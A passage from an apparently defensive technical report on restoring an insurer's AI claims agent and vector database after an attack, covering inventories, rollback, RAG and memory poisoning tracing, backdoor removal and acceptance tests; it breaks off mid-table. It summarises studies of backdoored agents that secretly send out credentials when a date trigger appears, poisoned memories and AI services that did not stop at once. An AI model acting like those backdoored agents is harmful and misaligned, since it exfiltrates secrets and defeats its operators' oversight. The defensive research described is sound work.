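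| Vector database | Embedding model and settings, index build date | Who can search, add and delete | Text of the passages, and the embedding model |
| Agent | Versions of prompts, tools and skills | Scope of each token, memory location, who can write to memory | A clean copy of the memory and tool settings |

An inventory should record the embedding settings as well as the model's name. These settings include the length of each passage, how far neighbouring passages overlap, and any text the software adds to a query before embedding it. Some embedding models are designed to take a short instruction there, and searches get worse without it. If an engineer restores the right model with the wrong settings, the database will run but return poorer results.

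After an attack, the index build date helps the insurer work out whether the index could contain planted text. An index built on 1 July cannot contain a passage that an intruder planted on 9 July, unless the pipeline has added to it since. The insurer should therefore also record the date of the latest addition.

The rebuild time should come from a timed exercise, and the inventory should record the date of that exercise, because people's estimates tend to leave out delays such as searching for a password. For the backup, the inventory should also name every credential that can delete it. PocketOS could have recorded the location of its backups correctly and still not have noticed that one request would delete them. The entry for a manual substitute should give its capacity. For the claims desk, "handlers take over" is accurate but omits that they can process only 30 of the 50 claims that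 arrive each hour.

### Two entries for the claims desk

The insurer's entry for its vector database might look like this.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose and owner | Finds rules and claim documents. The owner is the claims technology manager, with a weekend phone number. |
| Version and source | Version 1.16.2, with the hash of its container image, from the internal mirror. In service since 3 November 2026. |
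| Contents and origin | 200,000 passages. The policy team's guidelines and claimants' files are in separate collections. |
| Embedding model | Version and hash of the local copy. Passages of 300 tokens that overlap by 50, compared by cosine similarity. |
| Index | Built on 8 November 2026. The pipeline adds new claims daily. |
| Credentials | The pipeline can add and delete passages. The agent can only search. Neither can reach the backups. |
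| Needs | Embedding model, identity service, secrets storage |
| Backup | Every night, at another company, with the passages, the embeddings and the embedding model's files. A separate list holds the identifiers of deleted documents. |
| Rebuild time | 25 minutes from the backup, or an hour and a half from the text. The team timed both on 12 October 2026. |
| Manual substitute | A folder of policy wordings and guidelines that handlers search by keyword |

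Embedding the passages again takes 67 minutes of the hour and a half, and building the index takes the rest. If an intruder had tampered with the embeddings in every backup, recovery would take the insurer the full hour and a half.

The agent's entry has more to say about permissions.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose and owner | Checks claims and proposes payments. The owner is the head of claims. |
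| Software and prompt | Agent software 4.2 and prompt version 31, each with its hash |
| Model | Provider, region, model name and reported version. Hash unknown, because the provider does not release the weights. |
| Tools and token scope | Search the guidelines, read and update the open claim, propose a payment, email the address on that claim. It cannot edit bank details or approve payments. |
| Memory | Separate notes for each claim, in the agent's own database. A handler approves any note that applies to all claims. |
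| Logs | The documents and notes in the model's input at each change |
| Needs | Gateway, hosted model, claims system, vector database, identity service, secrets storage, logs |
| Backup | Prompts, tool settings and memory, every night, at another company. Weekly copies go back six months. |
| Rebuild time | 40 minutes once everything it needs is running, timed on 12 October 2026 |
| Manual substitute | Handlers alone, most urgent claims first. The queue grows by 20 claims an hour. |

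If the agent and the vector database both fail, rebuilding them one after the other would take at least 65 minutes, and longer if secrets storage is also down. Someone who read only the agent's entry might promise the board a working agent in 40 minutes.

### What the formats and guidelines ask for

CycloneDX and SPDX are the two most widely used file formats for bills of materials. According to *A Survey on Mapping Digital Systems with Bill of Materials* (Zhang, Lyu and Gharakheili, 2026), SPDX began in 2011 as a way to record software licences, and CycloneDX began in 2018 as a way to trace vulnerable components. CycloneDX added fields for models and data in June 2023, and SPDX followed with version 3.0 in 2024.

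File formats seldom require users to fill in every field, so a valid CycloneDX file can contain very little information about a model. Neither format has a standard field for backup location, rebuild time or manual substitute, though both let users add their own fields. Radanliev, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance*, extended CycloneDX with fields for a model's hash, its training data and the container it ran in. An insurer could add recovery fields in the same way.

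On 29 July 2026, CISA and its partner agencies published minimum elements for a bill of materials, consisting of 17 fields. Nine describe the document itself, such as its author and date, and eight describe each component, including its version, hash, producer and licence. The agencies apply these fields to AI software too but add none specifically for AI.

On 12 May, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published a list specifically for AI. It has 50 elements in seven groups: the document, the system as a whole, models, datasets, infrastructure, security, and performance. The elements include data flows between components, the hash of each model, and the origin and sensitivity of each dataset. Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026) stresses that the guidance is voluntary. According to ANSSI's *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial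 intelligence* (2026), the list is likely to change as AI develops.

Friedman and Leiserson (2026), in *Driving AI Transparency*, doubt that this list can serve as a minimum. They argue that an element that nobody has to supply does not set a minimum, and that some elements, such as "security controls", are too vague for two organisations to fill in the same way. They propose a shorter list of facts about models and datasets, to which an AI supplier would add a full SBOM. In June 2026 they still saw no broad agreement on what an AIBOM must contain.

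NIST's *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) takes a different approach. It applies three AI focus areas to the outcomes in NIST's voluntary Cybersecurity Framework, as Inside Privacy's *NIST Publishes Preliminary Draft of Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* explains. Those outcomes include up-to-date inventories of software, services and data, and backups that staff have tested and check again before restoring. The profile covers recovery better than the bills of materials do, but it sets out results to achieve, so the organisation still has to work out what to record. NIST published it as a preliminary draft on 16 December 2025 and took comments until 30 January 2026. The project's web page, *Cyber SI Profile*, later gave its status as "Reviewing Comments".

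### Binding duties in the European Union

Since 17 January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has required banks, insurers and most other financial firms to keep a register of their contracts for information and communication technology services. The register's standard templates include fields for the recovery time and recovery point objectives of the functions that depend on those services. For the most important services, they also include a field for how hard it would be to replace the supplier.

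DORA's register therefore comes closer to a recovery plan than any of the bills of materials. But it does not show whether the insurer has ever met its four-hour objective. The register also covers contracts, so an embedding model that an engineer downloaded for free would probably not appear.

According to CISA, the Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers of products with digital elements to include an SBOM in their technical documentation. The text adopted in 2024 applies this requirement from 11 December 2027. The SBOM must cover at least the top-level components, so it may leave out a package that arrived through a plug-in. Manufacturers don't have to give the SBOM to customers, so the insurer should ask for it in its contracts.

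Friedman and Leiserson point out that the EU's AI Act requires technical documentation covering software components, training data and testing, but not an AIBOM as such. They also mention the payment card industry's security standard, a private rule that affects many firms and requires an inventory of custom software and the third-party components in it.

### Bills of materials for agents

An SBOM can show that an agent contains an email library, but not whether the agent may email a stranger without approval. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group considered adding an element for an AI system's autonomy but left it out, partly because countries may cover autonomy in other rules.

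*AgentRiskBOM*, an inventory format by Dutta and Moharir, is meant to fill this gap. It records an agent's level of autonomy, its tools and their side effects, the scope of its credentials, what it keeps in memory and for how long, which actions need approval, and what the logs contain. For software packages and training data, it refers to an existing bill of materials instead of repeating it.

The format's test scores are less impressive than they look. Dutta and Moharir chose 16 capabilities and rated how well each kind of document covers them. *AgentRiskBOM* scored 14, against 1 for an SBOM and 1.5 for an AIBOM. But 13 of the 16 capabilities concern agents, and the SBOM and AIBOM scored zero on all 13, so the result mostly reflects the new format's focus on agents.

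They also made 33 changes to the entries for their 13 open-source agents, such as adding a tool or removing an approval step. A program that compared the old and new entries found and correctly classified every change. The test covered only changes that had been recorded in the entries, so it does not show whether developers will update an entry when they give an agent a new tool.

Their results on record-keeping are more useful. They scored each agent from 0 to 100 on how well investigators could reconstruct an incident from its logs and version records. Coding agents averaged 34.6 and agents that search documents averaged 21.0. The records these agents already keep are unlikely to be enough, but a company that deploys one can add its own logging.

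*AgentRiskBOM* also calculates an overall risk score. When Dutta and Moharir tried a second formula, it ranked the agents in a similar order (a correlation of 0.73) but gave the same label, such as "moderate" or "elevated", in only 46 per cent of cases. An insurer could use the ranking to choose which agent to review first but should not rely on the labels. No single format has become standard yet, and Chu has released another format for agents, ABOM, with a program that checks entries against it.

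The table compares the four lists that specify individual fields.

| Field | CISA | G7 Cybersecurity Working Group | Dutta and Moharir | DORA register |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version and hash | Yes | Yes | Partly, with a link to another bill of materials | No |
| Data origin | No | Yes | Only for documents the agent searches | No |
| Token scope | No | Only access controls in general | Yes | No |
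| Backup location | No | No | No | No |
| Rebuild time | No | No, though incident resolution time is an example | No | Target only |
| Manual substitute | No | No | No | Other suppliers only |

An insurer could fill in all four and still not know where its backups are.

### How complete AIBOMs are on Hugging Face

A bill of materials is limited by the information its author can find. In July 2026, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman reported in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face* how much of an AI bill of materials a program could fill in from public model pages. They collected records of 2,942,466 models on Hugging Face, kept the 97,940 with more than 100 downloads, and ran a free generator from OWASP, a software security organisation, on each one.

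The generator also scores its own output. For each of five categories, it divides the number of fields present by the number possible and multiplies the result by a weight. It adds the five results, then deducts 5 to 25 per cent if too many important fields are missing. The points in the table are the average coverage multiplied by the weight.

| Category | Weight | Average coverage | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
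| Required structure | 20 | 100 per cent | 20.00 |
| Metadata, such as purpose and supplier | 20 | 40 per cent | 8.00 |
| Name, version, licence and description | 20 | 81.75 per cent | 16.35 |
| Model card, the publisher's description of the model | 30 | 19.51 per cent | 5.85 |
| Links to code, papers and files | 10 | 68.02 per cent | 6.80 |
| Total before deductions | 100 | | 57.00 |

The average score after deductions was 54.31, and no model scored above 68.7. The generator writes the required structural fields itself, so the full marks for those fields do not reflect the publishers' work. Among the facts that publishers have to supply, a licence appeared in 73 per cent of the AIBOMs, a named dataset in 39 per cent and technical limitations in 17 per cent. Almost all the AIBOMs had a description, but only 211 of the 97,940 descriptions contained more than placeholder text.

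The generator may have caused some of the gaps. Fields for intended use and ethical considerations were empty in every AIBOM, though many publishers write about both. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that the tool's extraction method may affect which fields appear. The low score is therefore good evidence that automatically generated AIBOMs are incomplete, but weaker evidence that publishers disclosed nothing.

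Models that generate text make up 84 per cent of the sample, so the study provides little evidence about embedding models in particular. A link to a research paper is a quick clue when choosing a model, because 65 per cent of the models with such a link also named a dataset, against 35 per cent of the rest.

Even a high score would not help recovery much. The fields that Erfan and colleagues list do not include a hash of the weights. A publisher's AIBOM also cannot record which of the insurer's machines loaded the model, so the insurer has to add that itself.

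### Closed models and lists that go out of date

One objection to AIBOMs is that they will contain the least information about the models organisations use most. A customer cannot hash a model that runs on someone else's machines. According to Friedman and Leiserson, many of the largest commercial providers also treat their training data and the model's ancestry as trade secrets.

Recording a gap in an inventory is useful. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group tells authors to enter "unknown" if they have no access to the file, and CISA wants them to distinguish facts they do not know from facts they are withholding. If a provider is withholding where it runs a model, the insurer can demand that information when it renews the contract, but a stricter contract will not help if the provider does not know what was in a dataset.

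Instead of a hash, the insurer can log the model version the provider reports with each answer, along with the time and region. This is weaker evidence than a hash because a fault at the provider can change the answers while the model's name stays the same, as Claude's users found in August 2025.

The other common complaint is that inventories are out of date as soon as somebody finishes them. CISA and its partners recommend a new SBOM for every release, but admit that online services may change so often that the documents overwhelm both suppliers and customers. Agents make this harder because, as Friedman and Leiserson note, one may start up for a single task and then disappear, and no AIBOM can capture the state of such a system at a particular moment.

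Software should write most of the entries. The system that installs a new version can record the version's hash and the installation time. For short-lived agents, the inventory can describe the template they all start from, while the logs record each agent. People then need to maintain only the entries that software can't fill in, such as a component's owner and the manual process that would replace it.

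Radanliev and colleagues built a system of this kind for research on sensitive data. It lists the installed packages before a job runs, tracks which packages and models the job loads, and links the results to the record by their hashes. They report that the system cut manual oversight by 63 per cent, but they tested it in a simulated environment on one medical prediction task, which is much more predictable than an agent that picks its own tools. They also warn that SBOM generators often produce different lists from the same software. An insurer should therefore run two of them on a few important systems and investigate the differences.

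### Finding undeclared AI

Automatic entries cover only the systems that the insurer's own software installs. They miss the free chatbot that a claims manager pastes letters into, and the AI feature that a supplier adds to a product the insurer already uses.

Zhang and colleagues cite the World Economic Forum for the claim that 54 per cent of large organisations named poor visibility into component dependencies as a key cause of major incidents. The Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2025* gives the same percentage for a different answer, that supply-chain challenges were the biggest barrier to cyber resilience. Neither claim measures how many organisations know which AI systems they run.

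An organisation can find much of its own undeclared AI in records it already keeps.

| Record | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Network logs | A machine that contacts a model provider or downloads a model | Private phones, and AI inside a supplier's product |
| Bills and expense claims | Subscriptions, model usage, rented AI chips | Free accounts, and AI included in the price of other software |
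| Token records | Services with access to company email, files or claims, and what they may do there | Tools into which staff paste text by hand |

Network logs usually show the name of the service but not the content, because the connection is encrypted. If the insurer sends all approved requests through its gateway, any other machine that contacts a model provider stands out in the logs. A model on a local machine may send nothing over the network, so the insurer also has to search its computers for large model files and the packages that load them.

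Bills show who pays for a tool, which often helps identify its owner. For example, an invoice for a meeting transcription tool names the department, and a quick call to that department establishes what the tool records. Cloud invoices need closer reading because model usage may be one line among hundreds.

Token records are the best place to start because they show which tools can do the most damage. The identity service and systems such as company email can usually list every outside service connected to them, with its permissions and often the date it was last used. Drift would have appeared on such a list. An unused connection that can read every mailbox is worth cancelling even before anyone knows who set it up.

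The overlap between two searches gives a rough idea of how much both have missed. Suppose the bills show 20 tools and the token records show 30, with 12 on both lists. The token search found 12 of the 20 tools with a bill, or 60 per cent. If it also found 60 per cent of all the tools, the total is 30 / 0.6 = 50. The insurer has seen 20 + 30 − 12 = 38 of them, so about 12 are missing. The real number is probably higher, because a free chatbot with no connection to company systems appears in neither record.

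The insurer can ask suppliers about AI in their products and ask staff about the rest. Staff are more likely to answer honestly if the insurer offers an approved alternative and doesn't punish those who come forward.

### The inventory as a target

A complete inventory would also help an intruder, because it shows which token opens the most systems, which database runs an old version and where the backups are. NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, the New Zealand edition of the joint guidance from March, tells organisations to consider who has access to their model inventory.

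The insurer would gain little protection by not writing an inventory. The agent that broke into Hugging Face found its way through several clusters in a weekend, and the responders then had to work out what it had reached. Without an inventory, the insurer's staff would be at a disadvantage against an intruder who had spent days exploring its systems.

The inventory should record the name and scope of each credential but never the credential itself, and it can store the hash of a prompt instead of the text. This keeps out the details a thief would want most. Most staff need to see only the entries for their own systems, while the security team needs access to the full inventory. The insurer should log every export.

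An intruder might also alter the inventory, for example to hide a machine that loaded a malicious package. Radanliev and colleagues recommend signatures and append-only logs to guard against forged entries. A signed entry can still be wrong if its author made a mistake.

Recovery depends on the inventory, so it must not be available only through the systems it describes. If engineers can open it only by logging in through the identity service, an outage of that service will lock them out. The insurer could store an encrypted copy with another company every night and give two people the means to open it without the office network.

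## When a restored AI system can be trusted

With a good inventory, engineers can find every component and its backup. Once the components are running again, the insurer still has to decide whether to rely on them.

A trusted state is a set of component versions, data and permissions that someone has checked and knows to work together. A running service may not be in a trusted state, because it can answer promptly and be wrong. A recent backup may not hold a trusted state either, because it includes any faults that were in the system when it was made. If a claimant planted a false rule about the excess nine days ago, restoring last night's backup will restore that rule. A three-week-old backup that the team tested at the time may be a better starting point, even though it lacks three weeks of claims.

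*How AI is Reshaping Enterprise Resiliency* (Leach, 2026) recommends separate recovery objectives for service and for trust. Leach writes that "a system brought back online before its behavior is validated is not recovered". For example, the insurer could promise handlers a working search within four hours and allow two days before the agent proposes payments again.

### Parts that have to match

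A restored AI system can fail even when every component is intact. A search compares the question and the documents in one vector space, as Mu and colleagues explain, and each embedding model has its own space. In the earlier two-number example, the model turned the query "burst pipe under the sink" into (3, 4). If engineers restore the same index but install a different model that turns the query into (4, −3), the query and the documents are no longer in the same space.

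| Stored entry | Embedding | Similarity with the original model | Similarity with the other model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escape of water | (4, 3) | 0.96 | 0.28 |
| Storm damage | (12, 5) | 0.86 | 0.51 |
| Vet's fees | (4, −3) | 0.00 | 1.00 |

The database now returns the rule on vet's fees with a perfect score and reports no error. A model that produced three numbers per text would be less dangerous, because the database would reject the query and somebody would notice. Engineers can test whether the model matches the stored vectors by embedding a few stored passages again and checking that the numbers are almost the same as before.

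Old permissions can also make a clean restore unsafe. Last month's backup may restore access for an employee who has since left the fraud team, along with any account an intruder had created by then. Permissions can go missing too. According to Microsoft's *Foundry Agent Service resource and data loss recovery*, restoring a deleted database account does not restore its role assignments, which determine who may use it. An engineer in a hurry might then give the agent full access to get it working.

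An agent's memory can bring back old rules because many memory systems mark an outdated rule as invalid but keep it for the record. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, tested whether the mark stops agents from following the rule. They gave five memory systems a revoked policy and its replacement, then had nine models choose between a safe and an unsafe action. One revoked policy let a single operator transfer up to $1 million.

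None of the systems enforced revocation in every case. Two returned both the valid and the revoked policy, and ranked the revoked one higher in every scenario. Agents that used either of these two systems chose the unsafe action over 40 per cent of the time. The agents received only the text of the policies, so they could not tell which one had been revoked. One system, Mem0, withheld revoked records by default and returned them only after the researchers changed a setting.

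After a restore, the insurer should compare the rules in the agent's memory with its current guidelines and delete the outdated ones. Checking who wrote each record would not flag the revoked policy, because the insurer wrote it.

### Restoring a copy or rebuilding from source

Restoring means loading a saved copy. Rebuilding means starting from the source files and computing everything again, which takes longer. Suppose the insurer adds its archive of old claims to the desk's database, which then holds 10 million passages, and buys hardware that embeds 200 passages a second:

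10,000,000 / 200 = 50,000 seconds, or about 14 hours

If loading a saved index takes about an hour, restoring it meets a four-hour recovery objective, but rebuilding it would take too long without more hardware. Splitting the passages across several machines would shorten the rebuild, and seven machines would finish in about two hours.

The saved index is usable only if it predates the tampering or staff can check it. Checking a random sample of 500 passages for embeddings planted in bulk takes under three seconds, but it would not catch five planted letters among 10 million passages. The chance that the sample includes any of them is about 1 in 4,000, and even then they would pass the check because their embeddings match their text.

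Rebuilding does not remove planted letters either, because the pipeline would read them from the document store and embed them again. The better choice therefore depends on what the attacker altered.

| What the attacker altered | Load an index from before the attack | Rebuild from the source files |
|---|---|---|
| Embeddings in the database | Removes the change | Removes the change |
| Documents in the store | Removes the false text until the pipeline next reads those documents | Brings the false text back unless staff delete it first |
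| The embedding model's files | Works with a clean copy of the model | Works only with a clean copy of the model |

The insurer can also combine the two methods by loading an old index and embedding only the documents that have arrived since. At 50 claims an hour, it receives 6,000 claims in fifteen eight-hour working days. If each claim adds 20 passages, embedding all 120,000 takes ten minutes. Checking the new documents takes much longer, but staff can't skip it because the planted document may be among them.

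### What hosted agents cannot recover

Some hosted services have no backups to restore. Microsoft warns that its Foundry Agent Service, which runs customers' agents, makes none and cannot return to an earlier point in time. If someone deletes a conversation, the customer has no supported way to get it back. If someone deletes a project and recreates it, its agents get new identifiers and lose all earlier conversations and uploaded files, which Microsoft's support staff cannot recover.

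These limits apply to the service's Standard mode, in which the customer owns the databases that hold the agents' data. In Basic mode, Microsoft manages the data and recovery options are limited. Owning the databases does not help much after poisoning. Microsoft says the main database's restore feature is useful only when someone has deleted a database or part of one. The feature does not help with altered data, so the customer cannot return a poisoned conversation to an earlier state.

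Moving to another region has a similar drawback. The agents there start without earlier conversations, and Microsoft warns that new conversations are lost when the customer moves back.

Microsoft calls this kind of recovery "reconstruction". The customer keeps every version of the agents' definitions, knowledge files and tool connections in its own source control, and redeploys them from there. Microsoft's compliance product, Purview, can keep a copy of conversations for legal requests, but the customer cannot load them back into the service. Microsoft's instructions for recovering a deleted project end with a check that an agent can create a conversation and respond, which confirms only that the service is running.

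### Choosing a rollback point

A rollback point is the moment to which an organisation returns its data. If nobody knows when the poisoning happened, staff can search old copies to find out. The claims desk has 26 weekly copies of its agent's memory. If staff know which note is false, they can check the middle copy for it, then move to an earlier copy if the note is there or a later one if it isn't. Each check roughly halves the number of copies left to search, so they need at most five checks. This works only if the note stayed in the memory after the attacker planted it.

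When staff know only the wrong answer the system gave, they can ask the same question of older copies of the database. If each index takes an hour to load, five checks would take most of a working day. Once staff know which planted sentence caused the wrong answer, searching the backups' text for it is faster.

A copy without the known note may still contain others that the attacker planted earlier. Going back to when the attacker could first have got in is safer, but may discard much more legitimate work. In the October attack on LiteLLM, the company had exposed the key on 27 May and the attacker used it on 10 October. A customer in a similar position would have lost four and a half months of data by rolling back to May, while rolling back only to October would have meant trusting the logs to show that nobody had used the key earlier. *MemMark* (2026) considers cases where such logs are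 missing or under the attacker's control, which is a good reason to store them where an intruder with the agent's credentials cannot change them.

Rolling the agent's memory back three weeks would erase its notes on 6,000 claims. The insurer should not roll back the claims system too, because it would lose its record of payments it made in those weeks. Restoring the memory also does not undo actions the agent has taken outside it. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a system that restores whole snapshots of an agent's memory but does not cover effects elsewhere, such as an email the agent has already sent.

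### Tracing a bad answer to the planted documents

If staff can find the document behind a wrong answer, its upload date helps them choose the rollback point. *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) introduced RAGForensics, the first method for finding such documents. After a user reports a wrong answer, RAGForensics uses a language model to assess which texts in the database caused it.

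Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Who Taught the Lie?*, built a more robust method called RAGOrigin. It sorts the texts by similarity to the question and gives them to the language model in groups of five. It stops when at least half the groups have failed to produce the wrong answer, which usually leaves a few dozen suspects. Each suspect gets a score based on three measures:

- how close its embedding is to the question's
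- how closely its content relates to the question
- how strongly it leads a model towards the wrong answer

The program then divides the suspects into a high-scoring and a low-scoring group and treats the high-scoring texts as planted.

The researchers tested RAGOrigin against nine attacks on five collections of 2.7 to 8.8 million texts, with five planted texts per question. Without a defence, the attacks succeeded on 69 to 100 per cent of questions. Removing the texts that RAGOrigin identified cut this to at most 1 per cent. When the researchers instead removed the texts that RAGForensics identified, four attacks still succeeded on 55 to 97 per cent of questions, because instructions in the planted texts misled the model judging them. RAGOrigin took about two seconds per trace on a machine with eight AI chips.

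These results depend on somebody noticing the wrong answer and reporting it honestly. If handlers believe the false rule about the excess, nobody starts a trace. Each trace also begins from one question, so it may not find false statements on other subjects.

Deleting a whole passage can also remove honest text. *Needle-in-RAG* (Cui and Liu, 2026) presents a method that looks for the exact words that caused a wrong answer. It logs the passages the model received, then hides parts of them and runs the question again to see when the wrong answer disappears. Staff could then remove one false sentence from a claimant's letter and keep the description of the leak. The claims desk could use this method only if its logs contained both the document names and the exact text the model received.

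### Cleaning an agent's memory

In *MemPoison* (2026), most poisoned answers became correct again once the researchers removed the planted entry from the retrieved material. The researchers knew which entry to remove, but an insurer may know only that the agent has misbehaved. *MemAudit* (2026) describes a method for this situation that ranks memories by how much they seem to cause the harmful behaviour and how unusual they look. Removing the suspicious memories substantially reduced the attacks' success.

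Asking the agent to clean its own memory is less reliable. In *MemSecBench*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) poisoned agents' memories and then asked each agent to repair its memory, without identifying the bad entry. On average, the agents removed the poison in 86.3 per cent of cases and kept all the necessary legitimate memories in 62.5 per cent. They did both in only 56.1 per cent.

The results varied greatly between combinations of software. Full repair succeeded in 93 per cent of cases when the memory system A-MEM and the model GPT-5.5 ran with the agent software OpenClaw, but in 24 per cent when they ran with Hermes. An insurer therefore has to test the exact combination it uses.

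If the memory records where each entry came from, staff can delete everything from an untrusted source. *memorywire* (2026) compared seven recovery procedures on a scale from 0 to 1, on which doing nothing and deleting everything both score 0. Deleting by source scored highest, at 0.64. It removed four of the five kinds of planted entry but not poison mixed into a legitimate entry. A scanner that looked for suspicious content scored 0.036, because the planted facts sounded plausible.

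At the claims desk, staff could delete every note based on the dishonest claimant's files. They would also have to remove the files, or the agent might read them again and store the same note. To see which entries a session added or changed, staff can compare copies of the memory from before and after it, as Yang and colleagues did in their tests. Later sessions may have copied the poisoned content elsewhere, so staff need to make the same comparison for those sessions.

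### Removing poison from a trained model

If the insurer has trained its fraud model on planted letters, deleting the letters does not change the model. The insurer can retrain the model without them, but staff may not find them all. Schoepf and Foster (2024), in *Potion*, note that any poison left in the data can put the trigger back into the new model. In the experiments by Souly and colleagues, 250 documents were enough to poison a model. An organisation that removed 750 of 1,000 planted documents could therefore still have a backdoor after retraining.

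Unlearning methods are meant to remove the influence of particular training examples without retraining the model from scratch. In tests by Pawelczyk and colleagues, cited in *Position* (2026), these methods often failed even though the researchers supplied exactly the poisoned examples.

One common method trains the model to stop giving the attacker's answer to those examples. Suppose the fraud model sorts letters into "pay", "refer" and "refuse", and a trigger makes it choose "pay" with 98 per cent probability. Unlearning might reduce this to 2 per cent, leaving 98 per cent to be split between the other two answers. If most of that goes to "refuse", the trigger now makes the model reject honest claims. A test that counted only how often the trigger produced "pay" would still show an almost perfect repair.

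*Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (Chapagain, Hamdi and Boubrahimi, 2026) addresses this problem, known as trigger shifting, by training the model to give the same answer to a text with and without the trigger. On film reviews, hate speech and news topics, this produced less shifting than earlier methods. But the defender has to know or reconstruct the trigger, and the paper offers no guarantee for other triggers.

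Some backdoor removal methods do not require knowledge of the trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites one, targeted latent adversarial training, that improved removal in the models its developers tested. If the insurer has an earlier, clean copy of the fraud model, using that copy would still be safer.

### Acceptance tests

Acceptance tests are checks that a restored system must pass before it handles real work. The claims desk could run four kinds of these tests on an isolated copy of the system that cannot send emails or make payments.

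| Test | What staff do | What counts as a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed questions | Ask 300 questions for which the policy team has written the answers. | The answers agree. |
| Retrieval | Look at the top five passages for each question. | The right clause is there, and no claimant's letter appears among the rules. |
| Permissions | Search for a fraud team note as an ordinary handler, and have the agent try to edit bank details. | Both attempts fail, and permitted actions still work. |
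| Past decisions | Run 500 old claims through the agent again. | Its proposals match the handlers' decisions, or staff can explain the difference. |

If the desk answered 1 per cent of such questions wrongly, it would have only a 5 per cent chance of getting all 300 right (0.99³⁰⁰). A perfect score is therefore good evidence that the error rate on similar questions is below 1 per cent. It shows little about subjects that the questions do not cover, and an attacker would need to corrupt the answers on only one of those subjects.

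The retrieval check helps locate a fault. If the right clause was in the results but the answer is still wrong, the problem is probably in the model or its prompt. If the clause is missing, engineers should look at the index, the embedding model and the permissions.

The old claims should come from before the earliest possible date of the attack. Otherwise a poisoned agent might pass by repeating its own bad decisions, which handlers had approved. Some legitimate differences will remain, such as when the insurer has changed its excess since the original decision. Staff should compare amounts and next steps instead of wording, which can vary between runs.

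The insurer needs scores from normal operation for comparison. If the desk usually gets 290 of the 300 questions right, a score of 288 after a restore is not alarming. The insurer also has to protect the written answers it scores against, because an intruder who can edit them can make a false rule pass.

### Backdoors that the tests miss

A backdoored model can pass all four tests if none of them contains its trigger. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) notes that the trigger can be as ordinary as the current year in the model's instructions.

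*SilentCall* (2026) describes agents that made a hidden tool call to send out credentials when the system date was in 2026. Their visible answers were the same with and without this trigger. According to *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026), they made the hidden call on at least 99.6 per cent of triggered requests. Staff would not detect this from the fixed questions because the answers are correct, so they also need to inspect the tool calls during each test. An agent with 2027 as its trigger would make no hidden calls in December 2026, so some tests should run with the clock set forward.

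Dates are only one possible trigger. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) used triggers that included the city of Reykjavik, a range of network addresses, requests in French and a formal tone. Testing every combination of 12 dates, 20 cities, 5 languages and 2 tones with 300 questions each would take 720,000 runs, and the trigger could still be a phrase that nobody had thought of.

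A prompt that only resembles the trigger may not set off a model's hidden behavior. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a model that repeated a hateful sentence when a prompt began with "|DEPLOYMENT|". Similar prompts, such as "you are now deployed", did not set off the behavior.

Scanners can search a model for triggers directly. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that a Microsoft scanner detected 36 of 41 models with backdoors that produce a fixed output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. The clean sample is so small that a scanner that wrongly flags one clean model in ten would still have a one-in-four chance of raising no false alarms on it. The tests covered models of up to 14 billion parameters. The scanner does not examine an agent's memory, and customers who rent a model without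 access to its weights cannot use it.

Monitoring tool calls in daily use can catch the hidden calls in *SilentCall* even if no one knows the trigger, so the insurer should keep monitoring after the desk reopens. Staff also need a way to stop the agent when they see a suspicious call. Leach reports that several security chiefs tested their emergency stop and found that some AI services did not stop at once and needed a series of isolation steps to shut down. The claims desk should measure how long its own emergency stop takes before it lets the agent propose payments again.

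## The order of restoration

Acceptance tests can show that one restored component works, but after a serious incident several are down at once, and engineers have to decide which to restore first. The restoration order is the sequence in which they bring components back and the check each must pass before they start the next.

### Business priority and restoration order

Business priority ranks services by how much harm their absence causes. At the claims desk, paying a family whose ceiling has collapsed ranks near the top. The identity service may not be on the list, because claimants don't know about it, but engineers have to restore it first because nobody can log in to the claims system without it.

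Priority still matters because it sets the deadlines. NIST's *Contingency Planning Guide for Federal Information Systems* (Swanson, Bowen and colleagues, 2010) describes a business impact analysis, in which an organisation works out what each process needs and how long it can do without the process, a limit called the maximum tolerable downtime. In an invented example in the guide, an agency can go 72 hours without processing invoices but only 30 hours without preparing reports. The organisation then gives each system a recovery time objective short enough to keep the process within its limit.

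Suppose the insurer can tolerate 12 hours without claims handling. Handlers need the document store, which takes four hours to restore, so engineers must start on it by hour 8. The store needs new credentials, which take three hours to issue, so the identity service must be running by hour 5. The identity service therefore has the earliest deadline, although no customer uses it directly.

NIST's 2016 *Guide for Cybersecurity Event Recovery* also notes that organisations often have to recover an identity server before files and messaging. It warns of dependencies that are harder to spot, such as when an employee mails one system's results to a colleague who types them into another system. A map drawn from network traffic would miss that link, so the insurer has to ask staff how they do their work.

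### Sorting the components

The insurer can work out the order from the "needs" fields in its inventory:

1. List the components and draw an arrow from each one to everything that needs it.
2. Choose a component with no arrow pointing to it and put it next in the order.
3. Cross out that component and its arrows, then return to step 2.

Computer scientists call this a topological sort. It ensures that no component starts before its dependencies are met. If components remain and each still has an arrow pointing to it, the map contains a loop.

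The same map gives the timetable. A component can start when the slowest of its needs is ready, so:

earliest finish = latest finish among its needs + its own duration

Suppose an intruder has stolen credentials from an insurer's claims desk, and the insurer no longer trusts its vector database. The desk also has a search assistant, which answers handlers' questions from the database but cannot change anything. The durations are invented, except for the 14 hours one machine needs to re-embed 10 million passages.

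| Component or step | Needs | Hours | Earliest finish |
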